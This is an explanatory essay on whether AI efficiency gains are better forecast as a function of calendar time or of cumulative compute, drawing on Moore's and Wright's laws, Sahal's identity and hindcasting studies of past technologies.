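# Forecasting AI efficiency from cumulative compute or from calendar time

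## What is being forecast, and the two ways to forecast it

Training an AI model to a given standard takes less computing power each year, and computing power itself gets cheaper. Anyone who forecasts AI progress has to estimate how long both gains will continue and how fast. They can use a time-trend model, in which efficiency improves by a constant factor each year, or an experience-curve model, in which it improves by a constant factor each time some running total doubles, such as all the computing that developers have ever used for training. Both kinds of model are decades older than modern AI and come from the study of computer chips and aircraft factories.

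### The quantities

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train, test or run a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Run size is the compute used in a single training run. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when less training compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) tracked progress this way because scores on different tests are hard to compare, whereas a fall in the operations needed for the same score is easy to interpret. The fixed level can be accuracy at labelling images, or pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts unseen text.

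Suppose a model needed 100 units of training compute two years ago, and a newer method now reaches the same performance with 25. Algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold, or two doublings. This factor of four is also the compute-equivalent gain, because someone using the old method would need four times the compute to match the new one. A developer can use the gain to reach the old performance with 25 units, or use 100 units again and get a model that would have needed 400 with the old method. Those 400 units are the run's effective compute, which is its training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls the first option an "access effect", since more people can now afford the old performance, and the second a "performance effect".

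Hardware efficiency, as distinct from algorithmic efficiency, is the number of operations that chips deliver per dollar or per joule. Pilz and colleagues describe hardware as turning money into operations and algorithms as turning operations into performance, so gains in the two multiply. If chips also came to deliver twice as many operations per dollar during the two years of the example, the model that cost 100 at the start would cost 12.5 at the end. Hernandez and Brown likewise multiplied a 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. This gave a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute, a figure they considered more speculative than the rest of their paper.

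The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, because better training data also lowers the compute a model needs, and most measurements don't separate the two effects. The research group Epoch AI prefers "software progress" for this reason, in an essay for its *Gradient Updates* newsletter. Here, algorithmic efficiency includes gains from data unless the text says otherwise. This convention is awkward for distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The usual accounts leave out the compute used to train the larger model, so some of the apparent efficiency comes from that earlier compute.

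A compute-equivalent gain can vary with the amount of compute used. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define it as a function *f*(*C*), such that the new method with compute *C*/*f*(*C*) matches the old method with compute *C*. "Four times as efficient" is a complete description only if *f* is constant. Otherwise the gain is scale-dependent, and the description also needs to specify the run size.

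### Efficiency as a function of time

The time-trend model is

$$A(t) = A_0\, e^{gt}$$

where *A* is efficiency, *A*₀ its value at the start, *t* the number of years since then and *g* the growth rate. Efficiency doubles every ln 2/*g* years. In the example it rose fourfold in two years, so *g* is about 0.69 and the doubling time is one year.

The model takes its usual name, Moore's law, from an engineer's remark about chips. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, observed that putting more components on a chip lowers the cost of each one until manufacturing defects outweigh the saving. The cheapest number of components therefore has a definite value at any time. It then stood at 50 and had been rising by "roughly a factor of two per year". Moore saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, and projected 65,000 components by 1975. According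 to the Computer History Museum's *1965* entry on Moore's law, he slowed the rate in 1975 to a doubling every two years. (The 18-month doubling that MIT News, among others, attributes to the 1965 article is not in it.)

The original claim concerned one product over one decade. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) extend it to the hypothesis that the unit cost of any technology falls exponentially with time. They call progress under this law "inexorable" because it depends on the date and not on anything people control, such as spending on research.

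*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) expresses efficiency gains in doublings per year, with half a doubling as the Moore-like baseline, and considers a developer whose physical resources stay the same every year. The developer's cumulative useful computation grows linearly if efficiency is constant, and exponentially if efficiency keeps doubling on schedule.

### Efficiency as a function of experience

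The experience-curve model replaces the date with a cumulative input *X*:

$$A = A_0 \left(\frac{X}{X_0}\right)^{b}$$

Here *X*₀ is the running total at the start and *b* is the experience exponent. A one per cent rise in *X* raises efficiency by about *b* per cent.

This is Wright's law, named after T. P. Wright, director of engineering at Curtiss-Wright, who published "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes" in 1936. Colasuonno (1967), in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, dates the start of Wright's studies to 1922 and summarises his finding that the average labour per aeroplane, taken over all the aeroplanes built so far, falls by a constant proportion each time the total number built doubles. Later writers mostly used the labour in the latest aeroplane instead of the average. The exponent is negative for costs and positive for efficiency.

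The exponent *b* determines the learning rate. Each doubling of *X* multiplies efficiency by 2^*b* and cuts the resources needed for the same result by the fraction 1 − 2^(−*b*). In *Learning by New Experiences*, Mishina examines Boeing's wartime B-17 bomber plant, where the standard regression gives an exponent of −0.472 for labour hours per airframe. Since 2^(−0.472) is 0.721, each doubling of output went with 27.9 per cent less labour per airframe, or equivalently 39 per cent more airframes per hour of labour. (Mishina argues that the regression is biased, but the conversion holds for any exponent.) People quote both kinds of percentage, often without saying which one they are using.

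With an exponent of 1, every doubling of experience doubles efficiency and halves the compute required. With an exponent of 0.5, each doubling of experience reduces the compute required by 29 per cent, so efficiency doubles with every two doublings of experience. Epoch AI uses the term "returns to AI software R&D" for the experience exponent when experience is measured as cumulative research effort. If that exponent is 2, doubling cumulative effort quadruples efficiency.

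*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright considered only better manufacturing of a fixed design, whereas most algorithmic progress in AI comes from changing the design. Applying his formula to AI therefore assumes that progress from new designs follows the same curve as progress from manufacturing experience. This may be true, but it is a separate claim from Wright's.

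Even in a factory, cumulative output is a proxy for something harder to observe. Mishina notes that it could represent workers' skill or the feedback that reaches engineers, and that the alternative proxy researchers have studied most is elapsed time. Time would be the better proxy if people improve a process by thinking about it, whether or not the factory is producing anything, and this is the basic point on which the two models differ.

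### Which experience?

AI has no obvious counterpart to a count of airframes. Forecasters have at least five candidates, and they measure quite different things.

- The size of the largest training run. Some methods gain more over their predecessors as runs get bigger, so efficiency at the frontier can rise even when nobody has invented anything. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that this effect, and not the passage of time, lies behind most measured progress.
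- Cumulative training compute, the sum over every run to date. This is the nearest thing to Wright's variable: each run teaches developers something about how to do the next.
- Cumulative research compute, the sum of what researchers have spent on experiments that look for better methods. It leaves out the large runs that produce finished models.
- Chips produced. A running count of chips, or of the transistors on them, is the natural input for hardware efficiency. It has no direct bearing on algorithms.
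- Tokens served. A token is a short piece of text, and the total that models have processed for users measures experience in deployment. It bears mainly on the cost of running a model, and only indirectly on the cost of training one.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give the case for research compute a mathematical form. They borrow an equation from the economics of ideas:

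$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

*E* is the compute going into experiments at a given moment. A positive β means that each further percentage gain takes more compute than the last, and λ sets how strongly extra experiments speed up progress. When λ equals 1, the equation integrates to an experience curve, in which *A* raised to the power β grows linearly with cumulative *E*, and the long-run experience exponent is 1/β. Whitfill and colleagues leave human labour out of the main model because they assume compute is the bottleneck, but in an appendix they sketch a version that includes researchers.

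Any cumulative total must also specify whose experiments it includes, such as one company's or the whole world's. The right choice depends on how fast methods spread between laboratories.

Run size is the only one of these measures that is not cumulative. A laboratory that trains one 10-unit model a year for five years has a run size of 10 throughout and a cumulative total of 50 at the end. The two are easy to confuse because both have risen steeply for most of the history of deep learning, and "more compute, more efficiency" fits either. But they stand for different mechanisms. In Wright's law as Nagy and colleagues describe it, knowledge accumulates without loss, whereas a developer who goes back to small runs loses any gain that depended on scale. Run size is comparable to a factory's rate of output and economies of scale, which Mishina separates from learning. A formula with run size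 in the place of *X* may therefore have the same form as Wright's law but describe a different mechanism.

### Where the forecasts part

The models give the same forecast while the input grows at a steady rate, so the choice between them matters mainly when that rate changes.

In the earlier example, the compute needed for a fixed performance fell from 100 units to 25 in two years. Suppose that the world's cumulative training compute grew fourfold a year over that period, from an index of 1 to 4 to 16, and that the largest run also grew fourfold a year. A time trend in which efficiency doubles every year fits this history exactly. So does an experience curve with an exponent of 0.5, whether its input is cumulative compute or run size. Now suppose that annual training compute stops growing, so each year adds another 12 to the index, and that the largest run stays the same size. The compute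 needed for the same performance then changes as follows.

| Years after growth stops | Time trend | Cumulative training compute | Run size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 18.9 | 25 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 25 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 12.5 | 25 |

After four years, the time trend and the experience curve differ by a factor of eight, even though no data from the first two years could have distinguished them. Faster growth in cumulative compute would reverse the gap. If the cumulative total began to grow sixteenfold a year instead of fourfold, the experience curve would predict a requirement of about 6 units after one year, while the time trend would predict 12.5.

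Whitfill and colleagues estimated how a slowdown in compute growth might affect forecasts of AI ability. They measured ability by the evaluation group METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete at a given success rate. They used OpenAI's projections of its spending, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. On that basis, they forecast that agents will succeed half the time at month-long tasks in 2033, whereas simply extrapolating the trend gives 2029. For 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. These delays depend on the assumption that algorithmic progress slows along with compute. If algorithms instead improved with time regardless of compute, only the direct loss of training compute would cause a delay.

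Deliberate limits on compute raise the same issue. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which examines how states could check one another's compliance, assumes that algorithmic efficiency rises about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that required 10,000 high-end chips in 2022 would require about 1,000 in 2024, and inspectors would have to monitor a growing share of the world's computing to detect the same project. But if efficiency depends on run size or research compute, an agreement that limited them would also slow the efficiency gains that weaken it. Gundlach and colleagues argue that if most gains depend on scale, limits on compute may slow algorithmic progress substantially, whether from energy, chip supply or regulation.

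To use an experience curve, a forecaster must also forecast *X*, whereas a time trend needs only a date. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) consider the time trend more convenient for business as usual and the experience curve suitable for policy, provided that experience causes the improvement. If experience and efficiency have merely risen together, holding down *X* would not slow efficiency gains.

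## Why the two models agree while inputs grow steadily

In the example above, efficiency doubled each year while cumulative compute quadrupled, so the exponent is the ratio of their growth rates, ln 2/ln 4 = 0.5. Sahal pointed out in *A Theory of Progress Functions* (1979) that any two steady growth rates produce an experience curve in this way. Nagy and colleagues use the same argument to explain why the time trend and the experience curve forecast almost equally well for past technologies, even though they rest on very different ideas.

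### Sahal's identity

Suppose that the cost of one unit falls at a constant rate μ while cumulative output grows at a constant rate *r*:

$$c = c_0\,e^{-\mu t}, \qquad X = X_0\,e^{rt}$$

The second equation gives the date at which output reaches any particular total:

$$t = \frac{1}{r}\,\ln\frac{X}{X_0}$$

Putting this date into the first equation eliminates time:

$$c = c_0\left(\frac{X}{X_0}\right)^{-\mu/r}$$

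This is Wright's law, with an exponent of −μ/*r* for cost and μ/*r* for efficiency. The derivation does not assume learning. If costs fell only with time while output grew exponentially, a log-log plot of cost against cumulative output would still be a straight line.

Solar panels fit the identity closely. In 41 years of data from Lafond and colleagues, the price of solar modules fell at a logarithmic rate of 0.121 a year (about 11 per cent) and cumulative production grew at 0.318 (about 37 per cent). The ratio of these rates is 0.38, the same as the exponent they estimate directly by comparing each year's change in price with the change in cumulative production. If production keeps growing at its past rate, the two models therefore predict nearly the same annual decline in price, 0.1209 with the experience curve and 0.1213 with the time trend.

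Nagy and colleagues checked the identity on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They plotted each technology's estimated exponent against the ratio of the two growth rates, and the points clustered tightly along the line where the exponent equals the ratio. Lafond and colleagues got the same result for 51 technologies using year-to-year changes. The two datasets overlap heavily, so the second check mostly shows that the result holds under a different method.

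It is easy to read too much into this agreement. When Lafond and colleagues estimate the exponent from yearly changes, they use the formula

$$\hat{b} = \frac{\sum x_i\, y_i}{\sum x_i^2}$$

where *xᵢ* is the growth of the cumulative total in year *i* and *yᵢ* is the fall in cost, both in logarithms. If every *xᵢ* equals *r*, the formula reduces to the average fall in cost divided by *r*, which is μ/*r*, whatever made the cost fall. The check therefore measures how steadily the totals grew, and it would succeed equally well if experience had no effect at all. The fit is looser where growth was uneven. For wind turbines the ratio of growth rates is about 0.11 but the estimated exponent is 0.07, and for laser diodes the figures are 0.36 and 0.27. These two technologies have the most erratic cumulative totals in the dataset.

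### Why cumulative totals grow so smoothly

Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production rose roughly exponentially in almost every case. Yearly production is often much more erratic, but a bad year has a limited effect on the cumulative total because each year adds only part of it.

If a product's output has always grown by 10 per cent a year, everything produced before a given year amounts to ten times that year's expected output, so a normal year raises cumulative output by 10 per cent. If a strike halves the year's output, production is 45 per cent lower than in the previous year, but the cumulative total still grows by 5 per cent.

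Lafond and colleagues calculate the size of this smoothing for output that follows a random walk, in which the logarithm of output rises by *r* a year on average, plus random noise with variance σ². After a long time, and if the noise is small, the cumulative total also grows at an average rate of *r*, and the variance of its yearly growth is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{growth of the total}) \approx \sigma^2 \tanh(r/2)$$

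The factor tanh(*r*/2) equals (*G* − 1)/(*G* + 1), where *G* = *e*ʳ is the multiple by which output grows in a typical year. The factor lies between 0 and 1 for any growing product, so the total is always steadier than the output, and the smoothing is strongest when growth is slow. *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (Zadourian, 2024) extends the analysis to noise of any distribution.

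The formula is roughly accurate for real products. In Lafond and colleagues' data, the annual logarithmic growth of primary aluminium output averages 0.088, with a standard deviation of 0.256. From these figures, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.054 for the growth of cumulative output, and the actual figure is 0.040. Growth in magnesium output varies more, with a standard deviation of 0.634. The formula predicts 0.16 for the growth of cumulative magnesium output, and the actual figure is 0.21.

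This smoothing is much weaker for AI compute because it grows so fast. If yearly compute grows 4.1× a year, the factor is 3.1/5.1, or 0.61, and the standard deviation of the cumulative total's growth is 78 per cent of that of yearly compute. For aluminium, the formula gives 21 per cent. A sudden change in AI compute would therefore show up quickly in the cumulative total. If the growth of compute does change, AI data will test the two models better than data from most factories.

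Some of the smoothness in past data comes from how researchers fill in missing history. Records rarely begin with the first unit, so Lafond and colleagues estimate the starting total by dividing the first recorded year's output by the average growth rate, which assumes that earlier output grew at the same rate. Milk production grew by only 0.8 per cent a year, so its estimated starting total is about 125 years' output, which is so large that no plausible change in yearly production could move it much. Milk's experience exponent is 2.59, one of the highest in the dataset, because its yearly improvement of 2 per cent is large compared with the growth of its total.

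### What steady data cannot separate

Both mechanisms may operate at once. Suppose that efficiency rises at a rate *h* for reasons tied to the calendar, and also by *b* per cent for each one per cent rise in the cumulative total. It then grows at *h* + *br* altogether, and a forecaster who fits an experience curve alone will measure an exponent of

$$b + \frac{h}{r}$$

As long as *r* stays constant, every combination of *h* and *b* that gives the same sum fits the data equally well. A longer series doesn't help distinguish them if it only adds more years of the same growth.

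Nordhaus (2009), in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, gives a numerical example. An industry grows by 5 per cent a year and its costs fall by 1 per cent a year for reasons unrelated to experience. Its measured exponent is 0.2, although its true exponent is zero. If the true exponent is 0.25, the measured one is 0.4. (Output grows somewhat faster in the second case, because falling prices raise demand.)

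The estimates become unstable when a regression includes both time and cumulative output. Nordhaus tried this with the productivity of American non-farm business from 1948 to 2007. Cumulative output alone gave an exponent of 0.278, and time alone gave progress of 1.05 per cent a year. With both variables in the equation, the exponent rose to 2.149. Since cumulative output was growing by nearly 4 per cent a year, that exponent would imply that productivity was falling by about 7 per cent a year for reasons other than experience, which is absurd. Nordhaus also estimated exponents for 34 industries with and without a time trend, and the two sets of estimates were almost uncorrelated, with a coefficient of 0.009.

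A regression can separate the two effects only if the input's growth rate varies. Nagy and colleagues say that telling the models apart would take more cases of non-exponential production growth than their database contains.

Training compute has also grown steadily for most of the deep-learning era. Epoch AI estimated that the compute used for notable models grew 4.1× a year between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3.7× to 4.6×. Curves with a change of pace, a sudden jump or continuous acceleration did not fit reliably better than a plain exponential. Among the ten largest models at each date, growth slowed to about 4.2× a year around 2018. Testing the two models against each other requires a change of this kind, but the date and size of this one are uncertain and depend partly on whether the analysis includes two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo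 Zero.

Gundlach and colleagues use the 4.1× trend to convert amounts of compute into dates, the reverse of Sahal's substitution. This turns the gains they calculate as a function of run size into a curve over calendar years, which they can compare with earlier estimates of progress per year. The conversion works only because compute grew so regularly. That regularity also makes it impossible to tell from the earlier estimates whether time or compute was responsible for the progress.

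One way around the problem is to compare models that differ in compute but not in method. Whitfill and colleagues did this with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models come in several sizes but were trained in much the same way within each family. The length of task a model could complete rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, over about four orders of magnitude. This is useful evidence about what extra compute does for a given method, but not about what makes methods improve, because the method is the same throughout each family.

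### An illustrative slowdown in AI compute

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency has been doubling every eight months, or rising 2.83× a year, which is within the range of published estimates, and that yearly training compute has been growing 4.1× a year. The experience exponent is then

$$b = \frac{\ln 2.83}{\ln 4.1} \approx 0.74$$

Epoch AI's 4.1× is the growth in compute for individual models, so using it for the yearly total assumes a constant number of comparable runs. If the number of runs has been rising, total compute has grown faster than 4.1× and the exponent is lower.

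Now suppose the growth of yearly compute drops to 2×. The largest runs have not slowed to that rate. Compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. But the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown only about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have been expanding faster than the world's supply of compute, and that their growth would depend more directly on total chip production once they held a much larger share of it. Longer training runs also account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI expects lengthening runs to stop being worthwhile at around nine months, which frontier runs would reach in about 2027.

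If compute in the last year of fast growth is 1 unit, it was 1/4.1 the year before, 1/4.1² the year before that, and so on, so the total to date is 4.1/3.1, or 1.32. Compute over the next five years is 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 units. These add 62 units, bringing the total to 63.32, about 48 times its starting value.

| Year | Compute used in the year | Cumulative total | Growth of the total | Efficiency, time trend | Efficiency, experience curve |
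|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.32 | 4.10× | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.32 | 2.51× | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.32 | 2.20× | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 15.32 | 2.09× | 22.6 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 16 | 31.32 | 2.04× | 64 | 10.3 |
| 5 | 32 | 63.32 | 2.02× | 181 | 17.3 |

After five years, the time trend gives an efficiency gain of about 181× and the experience curve about 17×. The time trend reaches 17× in less than three years.

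Growth in yearly compute drops to 2× immediately, but growth in total compute takes several years to settle at that rate. The total's fractional growth in any year is that year's compute divided by all earlier compute. In the example, after a long period of 4.1× growth, earlier compute adds up to only 1.32 units, so the 2 units added in the first slow year multiply the total by 2.5. Earlier compute then becomes a larger share of the total each year, and the total's growth falls towards 2×.

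If growth in the total had slowed to 2× immediately, without this lag, the experience curve would have given a gain of about 13× instead of 17×. Using run size as the input also gives about 13×, because run size, unlike the cumulative total, does not include past compute. Whitfill and colleagues ignore the lag in their own forecasts. They multiply the future growth rate of compute by the past ratio of ability growth to compute growth, on the grounds that algorithmic progress adjusts to a new rate of compute growth within months.

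A mixture of the two mechanisms gives an intermediate forecast. If half of past efficiency growth came from the passage of time and half from cumulative compute, the five-year gain is about 56×. The historical record in this example fits gains of 17×, 56× and 181× equally well.

When compute growth speeds up, the experience curve gives the higher forecast. Suppose yearly compute grows 6× a year instead of slowing to 2×. Compute over the next five years is then 6, 36, 216, 1,296 and 7,776 units, and cumulative compute rises about 7,100-fold. The experience curve predicts an efficiency gain of about 685×, while the time trend still predicts 181×. Growth in cumulative compute again lags growth in yearly compute, at 5.5× in the first year before it approaches 6×.

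## Which model predicted better across past technologies

Steady growth makes the two models fit the same history equally well, so a fair comparison has to look at their forecasts. The standard method is hindcasting, in which a researcher fits each model to the data from before a past date, forecasts the later years and scores the forecasts against what happened. The researcher then moves the date forward by a year and repeats the process until the data run out. With 20 yearly prices and at least five years of data for each fit, the first date yields 15 forecasts, the next 14 and so on, for a total of 120.

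The usual score is the logarithmic error,

$$e = \log y - \log \hat{y}$$

where *y* is the actual cost and *ŷ* the forecast. A forecast of twice the actual cost and a forecast of half of it then have errors of the same size and opposite sign.

### Six formulas and 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues assembled what was then the largest database of its kind. They included every series they could find that recorded both production and inflation-adjusted cost (or price) for at least ten consecutive years, for a product whose unit kept the same function throughout. The 62 technologies came mainly from chemicals, hardware and energy. They used these data to test six formulas, each of which makes the logarithm of cost a linear function of different predictors.

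| Formula | What predicts cost |
|---|---|
| Moore | The date |
| Wright | Cumulative output |
| Lagged Wright | Cumulative output up to the previous year |
| Goddard | The current year's output |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | The current year's output and cumulative output up to the previous year |
| Nordhaus | The date and cumulative output |

Moore's formula is the time trend, and Wright's is the experience curve. In Goddard's formula, costs fall because of economies of scale, so its closest equivalent in AI is a formula based on the size of a training run.

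The Nordhaus formula was eliminated early because it fitted past data well but gave large and inconsistent errors on later data, the usual symptom of overfitting. The cause is the instability that Nordhaus found in regressions with both variables. Suppose that output grows at a logarithmic rate of 0.10 a year while costs fall at 0.05. An exponent of −0.5 with no time effect fits this history, but so does an exponent of −2 with a time effect that raises costs by 0.15 a year. A little noise in the data can shift the estimates towards the second combination. If output growth then slows to 0.08, the pure experience curve predicts a 33 per cent fall in cost over ten years, the pure time trend predicts 39 per cent, and the overfitted mixture predicts 10 per cent.

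The other five formulas produced 37,745 errors, or about 7,500 each. These are far from independent tests. A forecast for 1990 made in 1980 has the same target as one made in 1981 and nearly the same data behind it. Some technologies are also much harder to predict than others, and errors grow with the forecast horizon. Nagy and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model to the errors themselves:

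$$\sqrt{|e|} = (\alpha_f + \alpha_d) + (\beta_f + \beta_d)\,h + \text{noise}$$

*h* is the forecast horizon in years. The terms α_f and β_f are specific to each formula and are the same for every technology. The terms α_d and β_d adjust for each technology, and the model treats them as random draws from a single bell-shaped distribution. This is called a mixed-effects model. It needs 16 parameters, whereas a separate line for each technology and formula would need 620. The noise term allows for more scatter where errors are large, and for correlation between forecasts with nearby dates.

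Wright's formula predicted best, with Moore's close behind. For all five formulas, the square root of the error started between 0.16 and 0.19 (α_f) and grew by 0.024 to 0.028 a year (β_f). Nagy and colleagues describe this growth, about 0.025 a year, as 2.5 per cent. Their worked example uses base-10 logarithms, and on that scale mid-range values of both parameters mean that a typical forecast is off by a factor of about 1.1 after one year, 1.5 after ten and 3 after twenty. Forecasts have some error from the start because they follow the fitted line, which need not pass through the latest price.

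Forecast error depended much less on the formula than on the technology. The typical ten-year error rises from a factor of about 1.5 to about 1.6 between the lowest and highest slopes of the five formulas, but from about 1.2 to 2.2 between the slopes for the most and least predictable technologies. Nagy and colleagues estimated that, across both parameters, technologies varied roughly ten times as much as formulas. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

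Some of the small differences were statistically significant. Goddard's formula did worse than all the others at short horizons. The formula of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, which has an extra parameter, lost accuracy faster than Wright's as the horizon lengthened. Moore's also lost accuracy faster than Wright's, but that difference was only borderline significant.

Goddard's formula was weak at short horizons, and Nagy and colleagues conclude that cumulative output contains information that a single year's output lacks, which suggests real learning. They also conclude from the formula's respectable overall score that economies of scale matter. This second inference is weaker than it looks, because Sahal's argument applies equally to yearly output, so under exponential growth Goddard's formula would do fairly well even if scale had no effect on cost. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that technologies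 whose output fell would give a better test, and that the database has few of them.

### The two models head to head

Lafond and colleagues compared only the time trend and the experience curve, on 51 technologies. They fitted each model to just six years of data at a time, or five yearly changes. Each forecast started from the latest price instead of a fitted line. The time trend extended the average yearly fall in cost, while the experience curve multiplied its estimated exponent by the growth of cumulative output. Before pooling the errors, they divided both models' errors by the same measure of each technology's past cost volatility, so that a few erratic products, such as memory chips, would not dominate the average.

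In the vast majority of cases, the time trend and the experience curve erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. The experience curve did slightly better overall, especially at the longest horizons, but few forecasts reached that far, and Lafond and colleagues put little weight on the difference.

Solar modules show why such a test has trouble separating the models. If growth in their cumulative production had slowed by a fifth for five years, then at the rates given earlier, the time trend would have predicted a fall of 0.61 in the logarithm of price and the experience curve 0.48, a gap of about 0.12. But solar prices fluctuate from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.153, and the sum of five independent shocks of that size has a standard deviation of about 0.34. A single episode like this would therefore provide almost no evidence about which model was right. The hypothetical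 slowdown in AI compute described above would produce a five-year gap of 2.35 on the same scale.

The four products whose cumulative totals grew most erratically should be the most informative, but neither model fits best for all of them. Lafond and colleagues report how much of the yearly change in cost each model leaves unexplained. The experience curve leaves less unexplained for titanium sponge (0.075 against 0.099), while the time trend leaves less for laser diodes (0.202 against 0.227) and marginally less for wind turbines. The two models are nearly tied for magnesium. These figures measure fit to past data, not forecast accuracy, but they give no sign that the experience curve does better when growth is irregular.

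### Why Alberth found a much larger difference

By contrast, Alberth (2008) found in *Forecasting technology costs via the experience curve* that time was a poor predictor and that forecasts from cumulative capacity were "vastly superior".

Alberth set out the basic procedure in a 2007 working paper, *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve*, and later added the comparison with time. The paper covers 12 technologies, including gas turbines, nuclear plants, solar modules, memory chips, the Ford Model T and Brazilian ethanol. The procedure fits an experience curve to the first two data points, forecasts the price after one to six further doublings of cumulative output, then adds a data point and repeats. One doubling typically took two to six years, and three took six to twelve.

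The experience curve did well on these data. After six doublings, its average error was only about 5 per cent; for scale, costs would have fallen by nearly three quarters over the same span at a learning rate of 20 per cent. However, individual forecasts missed in both directions and partly cancelled out in the average, and only four technologies had a long enough history to be included. Giving more weight to recent years reduced the average error of longer-range forecasts but generally increased the spread of errors. Anyone who suspects that a technology's rate of progress has changed therefore faces a trade-off.

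Alberth also points out that converting forecasts from logarithms back into money introduces a bias. If one product costs half its forecast and another costs double, the logarithmic errors cancel, but the average cost is 1.25 times the forecast. An experience curve that is unbiased in logarithms therefore underestimates the average future cost.

The same two models may have tied in one study and differed so much in another because the studies chose different technologies and measured the horizon differently. Alberth deliberately chose technologies that were still growing, several of them very fast, and with only a dozen series, a few products can decide the result. Fitting to all earlier data probably doesn't explain the difference, because Nagy and colleagues did that too.

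Measuring the horizon in doublings changes which forecasts are averaged together, though not the forecasts themselves. Suppose that a product's costs fall by 20 per cent per doubling, and that its cumulative output doubles every year for five years and then once every three years. A time trend fitted to the first five years predicts that costs will keep falling by 20 per cent a year. Its forecast is too low by a factor of 1.6 after three more years, and by a factor of 3.8 after nine, when output has doubled three more times. A test organised by doublings averages this nine-year error with errors for products whose output doubled three times in only three years. Lafond and colleagues, who measure the horizon in years, would group it with errors from other nine-year forecasts, which are often large.

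The broader literature doesn't settle the disagreement. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) systematically searched for studies that extrapolate technological trends and found 25 among 5,498 results. They note that no forecasting method is generally accepted as the best.

### Models against experts

Forecasters can also ask experts instead of using either formula. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way, Verdolini and colleagues, 2021) tested expert and model forecasts for six energy technologies. These were nuclear power, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell, according to *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, an article from the European Union's research service CORDIS. For each technology, Meng and colleagues generated model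 forecasts as if from various past years. They then compared both these forecasts and ones that experts had actually made with observed costs in 2019.

*Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, compares experts' cost forecasts for six technologies with those of four statistical methods, some driven by deployment and some by time. The methods' central forecasts were closer than the experts' to the average observed cost for five of the six technologies. The methods' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges were also much more likely to contain the observed value. For 2030 costs, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, which is worrying because the experts' earlier ranges had often missed the observed value.

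Both approaches were too pessimistic, with central forecasts for 2019 above actual costs for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because widespread policies, along with social and market forces, changed the structure of the whole energy sector. Because the technologies shared those conditions, the six results are closer to one trial than to six independent ones. The forecasts also looked no more than ten years ahead, and the researchers caution against concluding that models generally beat experts. The results are still a useful warning for AI forecasters, because averaging a time trend with an experience curve does little to reduce the error when both are wrong in the same direction.

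Experts may do better when asked how complex a technology's design is and how much customisation it needs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method from Sievert and colleagues that uses these answers to select a range of experience exponents from comparable technologies when there is too little deployment data to fit a curve. For concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 per cent.

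### Limits of the hindcasts

The series in these databases come largely from published experience curves. Researchers tend to draw them for products that succeeded and got cheaper, so both models probably look more reliable than they would in a random sample of technologies. Lafond and colleagues narrowed the selection further, keeping only products with a significant rate of improvement and growing production. Many of their series cover chemicals and come from a 1972 collection by the Boston Consulting Group. Most of the data are prices. These can change even if the technology doesn't, when competition increases or a manufacturer sells below cost to build a market.

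The databases' bias toward products whose output grew matters most for choosing between the models. Products whose output collapsed would test the models most clearly, but they are rare in the data, partly because researchers excluded them.

These hindcasts also gave the experience curve the actual future output, which a real forecaster would have to predict. They tested only whether the curve converted output into cost correctly. A slight win for the experience curve may well become a loss once the forecaster has to predict output too. Errors in predicted output affect the cost forecast through the exponent. With the illustrative AI exponent of 0.74 from the previous section, overestimating future cumulative compute tenfold would inflate predicted efficiency 5.5-fold.

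Alberth describes Schaeffer's review of old solar power forecasts, which found that neither engineers' estimates nor experience curves had been very accurate. One reason was that forecasters had assumed production would keep growing at recent rates, sometimes as high as 50 per cent a year, but it didn't.

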